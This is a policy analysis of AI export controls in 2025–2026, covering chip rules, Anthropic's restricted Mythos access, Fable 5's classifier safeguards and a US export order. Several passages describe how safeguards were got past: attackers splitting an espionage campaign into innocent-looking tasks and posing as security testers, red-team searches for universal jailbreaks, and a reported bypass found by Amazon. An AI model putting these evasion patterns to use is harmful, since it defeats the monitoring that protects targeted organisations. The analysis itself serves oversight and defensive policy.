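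The building would have to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside auditor would check this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. Guards would patrol day and night, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military could enter only with an escort. The company would report its stock of chips twice a year and could lose its status if it broke the conditions.

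An American cloud company could instead build the data centre under a form of validated status that covered many countries. It could put no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. To place 70,000 such chips in Brazil, it would therefore need at least a million worldwide. It would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

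Once the Brazilian company had its data centre, it could sell access to AI models, but it needed the bureau's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. It also could not store the weights of a leading closed American model in a building that it both owned and ran. It could download and run any open-weight model without permission.

### Why the rule left out open weights

American export law generally does not control technology that someone has already published, and the bureau followed this practice by exempting published weights. The bureau also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. It drew on a 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency, the NTIA, which found that open models bring in researchers with fewer resources and let people use AI without handing their data to a third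 party. The exemption also seemed to give up fairly little, because closed models had historically been more advanced, as the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes.

A further exemption covered closed models that were no better than the best open one. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations would be exempt from the licence requirement. The rule thus applied a marginal-risk test, which makes some sense because weights don't need heavy security if they are no more useful than weights anyone can download.

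The result was still odd, because an American developer needed a licence to send its weights to a guarded building in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone there to download. The rule dealt with theft and smuggling, and left the decision to publish to the developer. The test for closed models also used an average of general benchmarks, so a model could be unusually good at hacking or virology and still count as no better than the best open one.

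*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes too far in concluding that such exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic, because the weights of a closed model well ahead of its open rivals would still be worth stealing. But the control could protect a new capability only until open models caught up. At the lag that AISI later measured for hacking, that would have been four to seven months. The rule also placed no new limits on access to hosted models or on the websites that host open weights. The government did restrict access to hosted models in one case in June 2026, and the websites became a bigger concern after Kimi K3.

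### The end of the rule

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the responsible official told staff not to enforce it and that the department promised a replacement. Formal repeal was slow to follow, and eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations, still contained the exception for allied countries in August 2026.

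*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the department's reasons as the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. It also reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider exports to China case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 TPP and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The 21,000 limit is more than four times the score at which the Diffusion Rule began to cover a chip. The bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips eligible for this review.

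Other buyers got easier terms too. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have given the Emirates the same basic quota as Brazil.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Gupta and Reddie think the rule was easy to abandon because nobody had defined the harm it was meant to prevent. Biden's officials worried about biological weapons and hacking, but they wrote a rule about quantities of computing power. That focus on quantities let their successors treat the limits as open to commercial bargaining.

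Gupta and Reddie also object that training compute is a poor proxy for harm, because small systems can be dangerous. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has compiled a dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute threshold would catch AI weapons like these. But they are battlefield systems, for which a small, single-purpose model may be enough. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 are all large general-purpose models, so compute is probably a better guide to hacking ability. It is a worse guide in biology, where specialised tools such as AlphaFold need far less computing than large language models.

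Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective. At the rate of progress seen in image recognition, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a quarter of that after 18 months, and the rule would no longer cover it. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover such models, but the exemption for models no better than the best open one could only raise it. The rule could therefore keep up with the most advanced models, but it could not keep a particular dangerous skill scarce.

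The best argument for using compute is that a regulator can measure it before a model exists, because developers know in advance roughly how much a training run will take. Nobody can test a model for hacking ability until it is trained, and by then a thief may have copied the weights. Officials deciding whether to let 70,000 chips go to Brazil have even less to test, because the buyer may not yet know what it will train on them.

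Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is measurable and that chips are easy to count. They would require chip makers to lend new hardware to evaluators, who would test whether it makes dangerous capabilities easier to develop. But AI chips are general-purpose, so any much faster chip would probably make them easier to develop. Their proposal for models is more promising. Government testers would continually test models on dangerous tasks, and the Commerce Department would revise its thresholds as soon as, for example, a cluster of mid-range chips proved sufficient for finding software flaws automatically. The department would still use compute thresholds to decide which models and buyers need attention, but would set those thresholds based on test results.

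### Whether chip controls slowed Chinese models

Chip controls are mostly about competition with the Chinese state, but they also matter for criminal misuse. If the controls delay Chinese developers, they also delay everyone waiting for those developers to publish models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Gupta and Reddie point out that the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek trained state-of-the-art models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. So the controls did not stop Chinese companies from building very capable models. We cannot tell from this how much better those models would have been, or how much sooner they would have been built, with unrestricted chips.

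Smuggling makes the effect harder to judge. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company questioned in recent press reports, was doing so. He described new software for detecting smuggling, but said no company could stop it alone.

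Huang has an obvious interest in defending Nvidia's conduct, so his admission that smuggling happens is more credible than his account of what the company believed. Neither statement quantifies the smuggling. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists the scale of the diversion among the questions senators pressed. If smugglers supplied only a small share of Chinese developers' chips, recent Chinese models show roughly what is possible under the controls, whereas a large share would mean they show what is possible when the controls fail. Mollman also reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies can use restricted chips remotely, without bringing them into China.

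The Diffusion Rule might have helped reduce chip smuggling. A company in Singapore would have needed the bureau's approval for any large purchase, and a validated company would have had to account for its chips twice a year. A smuggler could still have lied on the forms, and the bureau would have needed enough inspectors to catch the lies.

One can read all this as evidence that chip controls work. Chinese companies have plenty of money and skilled engineers, yet in October 2026 Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was six to seven months behind on hacking. People also rarely smuggle what they can easily buy, so the smuggling suggests that the controls made chips scarce in China. On this view, the government should have enforced the controls better and should not have approved the H200.

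The controls may instead have achieved little. Developers who can study a leader's products often catch up within months, so the lag might have been about the same without the controls. A shortage of chips may even have pushed Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's June model on AISI's three simulated networks.

The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by no more than the six or seven months by which they lag American ones. The controls caused the whole lag if Chinese developers would otherwise have been level, and less of it if they would have been behind anyway. The delay could be longer than the lag only if Chinese developers would otherwise have taken the lead, which is possible but seems unlikely. Training costs halve every six and a half months, so controls that only doubled the cost of training would cause a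 delay about as long as the whole lag. Overall, a delay of a few months is the most plausible estimate, at least for hacking.

The H200 sales may eventually provide better evidence. If a shortage of chips was holding Chinese developers back, the lag should shrink as they start using the H200s, unless smuggling and remote access had already given them most of what they needed.

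## Restricted access to Claude Mythos for cyber defence

Like the officials behind the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic tried to gain time, but it controlled who could use one model rather than where chips and weights could go. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, warned that hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them. It listed 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies and never held its weights, so Anthropic could end anyone's access.

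Starting with these companies made sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 members on 2 June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. That brought the total to about 200 in eight weeks.

### How far ahead the model was

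When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?* quotes a test that, unlike such examples, shows how often the model succeeds. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched targets. That is about one full takeover per 700 attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts.

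The British institute AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. In its "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a target to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

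AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. But neither network had active defenders, and the model began with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies, but not how it would do against a well-defended bank.

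Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch thought Mythos Preview's practical benefit for finding flaws was unclear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

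Firefox is a more favourable case. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla later fixed 271 in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. This comparison doesn't seem to hold the amount of searching constant either, so it cannot settle the question.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that recent gains in both programming and finding flaws fit long-term trends. That is compatible with Epoch's results, since the unusual jump was in exploiting flaws. If Epoch is right, Anthropic mainly withheld the skill that attackers lacked, and defenders outside Glasswing could still find many flaws with public models. Mythos Preview would still have saved them time, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

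### A public version with safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It gave the Glasswing organisations Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards in place. Fable 5 has remained available since, apart from a suspension after a US export order that month.

Fable 5's safeguards rely on *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Honest users whose requests are flagged still get an answer from a good model rather than a refusal, so Anthropic could make the classifiers oversensitive. At launch, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests.

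Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none. However, single requests are the easiest kind to catch. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker before the harm becomes widespread.

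To catch attackers who spread their work over many requests, Anthropic began storing all traffic to models of this class for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode existing contracts under which Anthropic kept no data, and that customers could not opt out. This is a drawback for a bank or hospital with confidential records. By the autumn, some organisations had exemptions.

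In August, Anthropic tried another way to reach more defenders, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not give the model their own instructions, so they could not simply ask for an exploit. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, and anyone can copy open-source code, so Anthropic still needs to know who its customers are.

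### Vetting and monitoring

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos models through three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
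| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose a firm with ten employees tests other companies' defences and wants Red Team Access. If it has no recognised accreditation, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with professional certificates. It also needs evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. It must state that it checks its employees' backgrounds, controls their devices and uses phishing-resistant logins. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. It needs a second approval to work for clients, who may receive only finished reports or repairs that the firm's staff have reviewed.

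Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, and its staff review requests that automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

An earlier version of the rules, also called Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, says Anthropic might refuse an applicant if it cannot confirm the applicant's identity or fears that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access, so an electricity company outside the US that needs this tier depends on American officials as well as on Anthropic.

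These checks make it harder to pose as a defender, but much of the security evidence is the applicant's own word. The checks also cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a thief who takes over an approved account, which is why the limits on users and the review of flagged requests matter.

OpenAI had its own Trusted Access for Cyber programme before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI would release a similar model only to a small group through that programme. According to the security blog AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted one such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders on 30 April.

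OpenAI also launched GPT-5.5, a general model that finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Epoch notes that no cyber catastrophe followed. This is modest evidence that Anthropic could have released a model with safeguards sooner, though the version of Mythos Preview that partners used was considerably stronger than GPT-5.5. Since June, the two companies' approaches have looked similar. Both offer the public a model with safeguards and place fewer restrictions on vetted users.

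Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a concern about fairness. A security firm's success used to depend largely on its staff, data and equipment, and now also depends on whether an AI company grants it access. The published criteria help a refused applicant understand the decision. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and it sells its own security tools.

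### What a host can see

An earlier case shows why Anthropic wanted to check identities and keep data. In November 2025 it disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

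Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

But the safeguards had not stopped the first break-ins. The attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and claimed to work for a security company that was testing defences. A classifier that checks each request separately can easily miss such an attack. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. A better model would make fewer such mistakes.

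The newer rules address both weaknesses. Applicants who say they test defences professionally must now prove it before the safeguards are lifted, and Anthropic can use stored traffic to connect requests that look innocent separately. Detection still has gaps, however. In a later study of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic found that all of them fitted an existing framework for classifying attacks, but that the framework had no categories for the behaviour that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. A host may therefore recognise each technique and still misjudge how serious a campaign is.

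### Whether defenders used the head start

Organisations that could repair their own code used the time well. Mozilla made 271 repairs, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, mentions a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times its usual number of patches. Restricted access was not the only way to benefit, since business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the public model Opus 4.7.

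Open-source software fared much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects, many of which rely on volunteers. According to the security mailing list Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs. The number without a known repair roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

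In May, Anthropic could fairly say it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That period has now passed for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by then. Even if all 629 repairs were to flaws in that group, only 39% of the group would have been repaired after more than five months.

The situation may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and some reports may be mistaken because Anthropic sent them without outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the November total excludes many duplicates found since October, so the May figure may be slightly too high. None of this seems likely to explain thousands of missing repairs.

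People could not check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic's models had found by November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Someone then had to write a report, and a maintainer had to read it, write a fix and test it. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. According to the May report, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can include only flaws already patched.

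Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. Withholding the details of unrepaired flaws is reasonable, since attackers could use them. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that it has not changed the details.

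The published figures have problems too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 repairs but its detailed ledger showed 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these numbers. They suggest discounting Anthropic's early totals of serious flaws in open-source software, and perhaps also the 10,000 that its partners reported.

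Garrity's figures date from around the end of August, about when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. By then Anthropic's models had found 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of 421 repairs. So the head start protected users of Firefox and other well-staffed products much more than users of volunteer projects. Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, but the fund provides credits for using Claude, which do not directly give maintainers more time.

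Many other defenders joined late or not at all. The 11 partners named in April were all American, and the water and power companies named in the June expansion had two months less to prepare. Independent researchers could not apply for Mythos models until October. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends publicly funding the search for flaws in open-source software and extending programmes like Glasswing to industrial control systems, whose operators often fix flaws slowly.

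Access to a better model would not have helped some victims. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* describes how criminals used a known flaw to break into Canvas, an online teaching platform, in late April, exposing 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. They used the same flaw again eight days later because nobody had fixed it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

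PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its security team released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found them before attackers did.

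*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had already known about one bug for two years. Better AI may have shown how serious the problem was, but somebody still had to prioritise the repair, and that was still true after Project Glasswing's first six months.

Word of the flaws then leaked before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. So even if AI did find the flaws first, attackers were trying to use them before most website owners had a patch to install.

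Publishing the fixes also helped attackers, who could work backwards from them, as with the Firefox fixes. Arghire reports mass activity shortly after the release. *PHP2Shell*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes researchers using AI to build working attacks and defenders using it to test fixes. Website operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline while they updated.

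Popular AI points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had found. This is hard to judge because attackers could not break into servers that had been taken offline, and intruders who steal quietly may go unnoticed for months.

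Restricting access to models could have done little about the leak or the two-year delay, but it could have helped in the days between the leak and the repair, when an attacker had to turn a rumour into a working exploit. A host could block someone using its model for that, although by October an attacker could download GLM-5.3 instead. Keeping the flaws secret until the repair was ready and installing it within hours were more useful controls, and these were up to the PHP maintainers and the companies that run web servers. Even these controls would have left some servers exposed. Arghire notes that many run outdated versions of PHP, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported on 26 October that a further serious flaw would not get an emergency repair.

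## The June 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, the US government ordered it to keep both models from foreigners. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The order was a model-level control because it named two products and did not cover similar ones, but the government imposed it through a law written for exports.

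### From a voluntary review to a compulsory licence

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls it "light-touch". The order told federal agencies to strengthen their own defences, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. It did not require developers to get a licence to release a model.

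On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before providing the Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

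The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026), so it disabled both models worldwide that evening. Its older models stayed online.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the order. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would initially limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

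Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In a letter quoted by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

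### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

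David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

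Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, describing a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI in China, so the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn it by sending a letter to an American company.

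If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero. But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to produce. The government might reasonably have worried that the same bypass would unlock harder tasks that weaker models could not do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models. It also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion would weaken the government's case, but the account of it comes from Anthropic.

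The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A source told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and wanted the model taken down within 90 minutes. That source also said the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. These sources are anonymous and most have an interest in the dispute, so it is hard to say who was unreasonable.

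Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put the company on a security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some people suspected the export order was retaliation. The request to OpenAI counts somewhat against this, since it suggests officials were worried about powerful models generally. However, Anthropic received an order after a launch, rather than a request before one as OpenAI did.

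The bypass does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since partners already had that model without the cyber safeguards. The concern about foreign intelligence services explains this better, because a spy with a partner's account could have used the model freely. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

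One result was a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests from users doing ordinary programming.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposed criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. With such a scale, officials would have known in June which facts to establish before acting, but it would not have settled the argument, because the parties disagreed about the facts. Someone other than the companies should probably score their models too.

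### Sorting users by nationality

An AI company typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have identified foreign citizens inside the United States, such as a Canadian programmer in Ohio. To keep the service running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the identity documents of a very large number of people, and its business customers would have had to do the same for their staff.

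Even if Anthropic had been able to sort users perfectly, the order would have caused problems for some companies. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an American legal software company with developers in Canada. Its American staff could have kept using Fable 5, but their Canadian colleagues would have lost access.

AI developers employ many foreigners, and Rozenshtein points out that the restriction might have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. The order would have affected fewer than that, since some have become citizens or permanent residents, but the number would still have been large.

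Nationality is also a weak test of who is dangerous. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a company in Delaware, while a rule based on citizenship shuts out the security team of a German hospital. Checks on an organisation's work, staff and security, like those Anthropic later introduced for security professionals, are more relevant to misuse, but they are slower, which is a disadvantage in an emergency.

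The government moved in this direction within two weeks. The 26 June letter exempted foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Access to Mythos 5 then depended mainly on which organisation a person worked for.

### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other, from the export regulations, lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use an item.

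The department can impose the second kind of requirement by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

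The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send a request to a data centre, which runs the model and returns only the answer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

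Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** Export law fits these best, and the 2025 rule on chips and weights had already covered some of them. But customers never receive Anthropic's weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect its foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could arguably include attack code written by a model. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if the safeguards could not reliably block such answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.
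- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but is the hardest to reconcile with the bureau's earlier position.

Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible. Mayer Brown seems more doubtful, noting that the letter did not identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly needed to develop or use. The rule on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to France and China.

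Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised similar questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and lists Senate passage as pending. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*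 (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, the bill's Senate sponsors argue that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. This suggests that the power was missing, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. Even with the new law, the department would still need grounds for treating a particular model as a controlled item.

The courts did not settle the matter either. Legion LegalTech, the company with Canadian developers, sued the government in June, arguing that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, but its lawyer complained that the government could still act "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government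 could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and a court might again have no time to rule on it. Developers also have good reasons to negotiate instead of suing, since they will want officials' cooperation for their next release.

### The framework that nobody published

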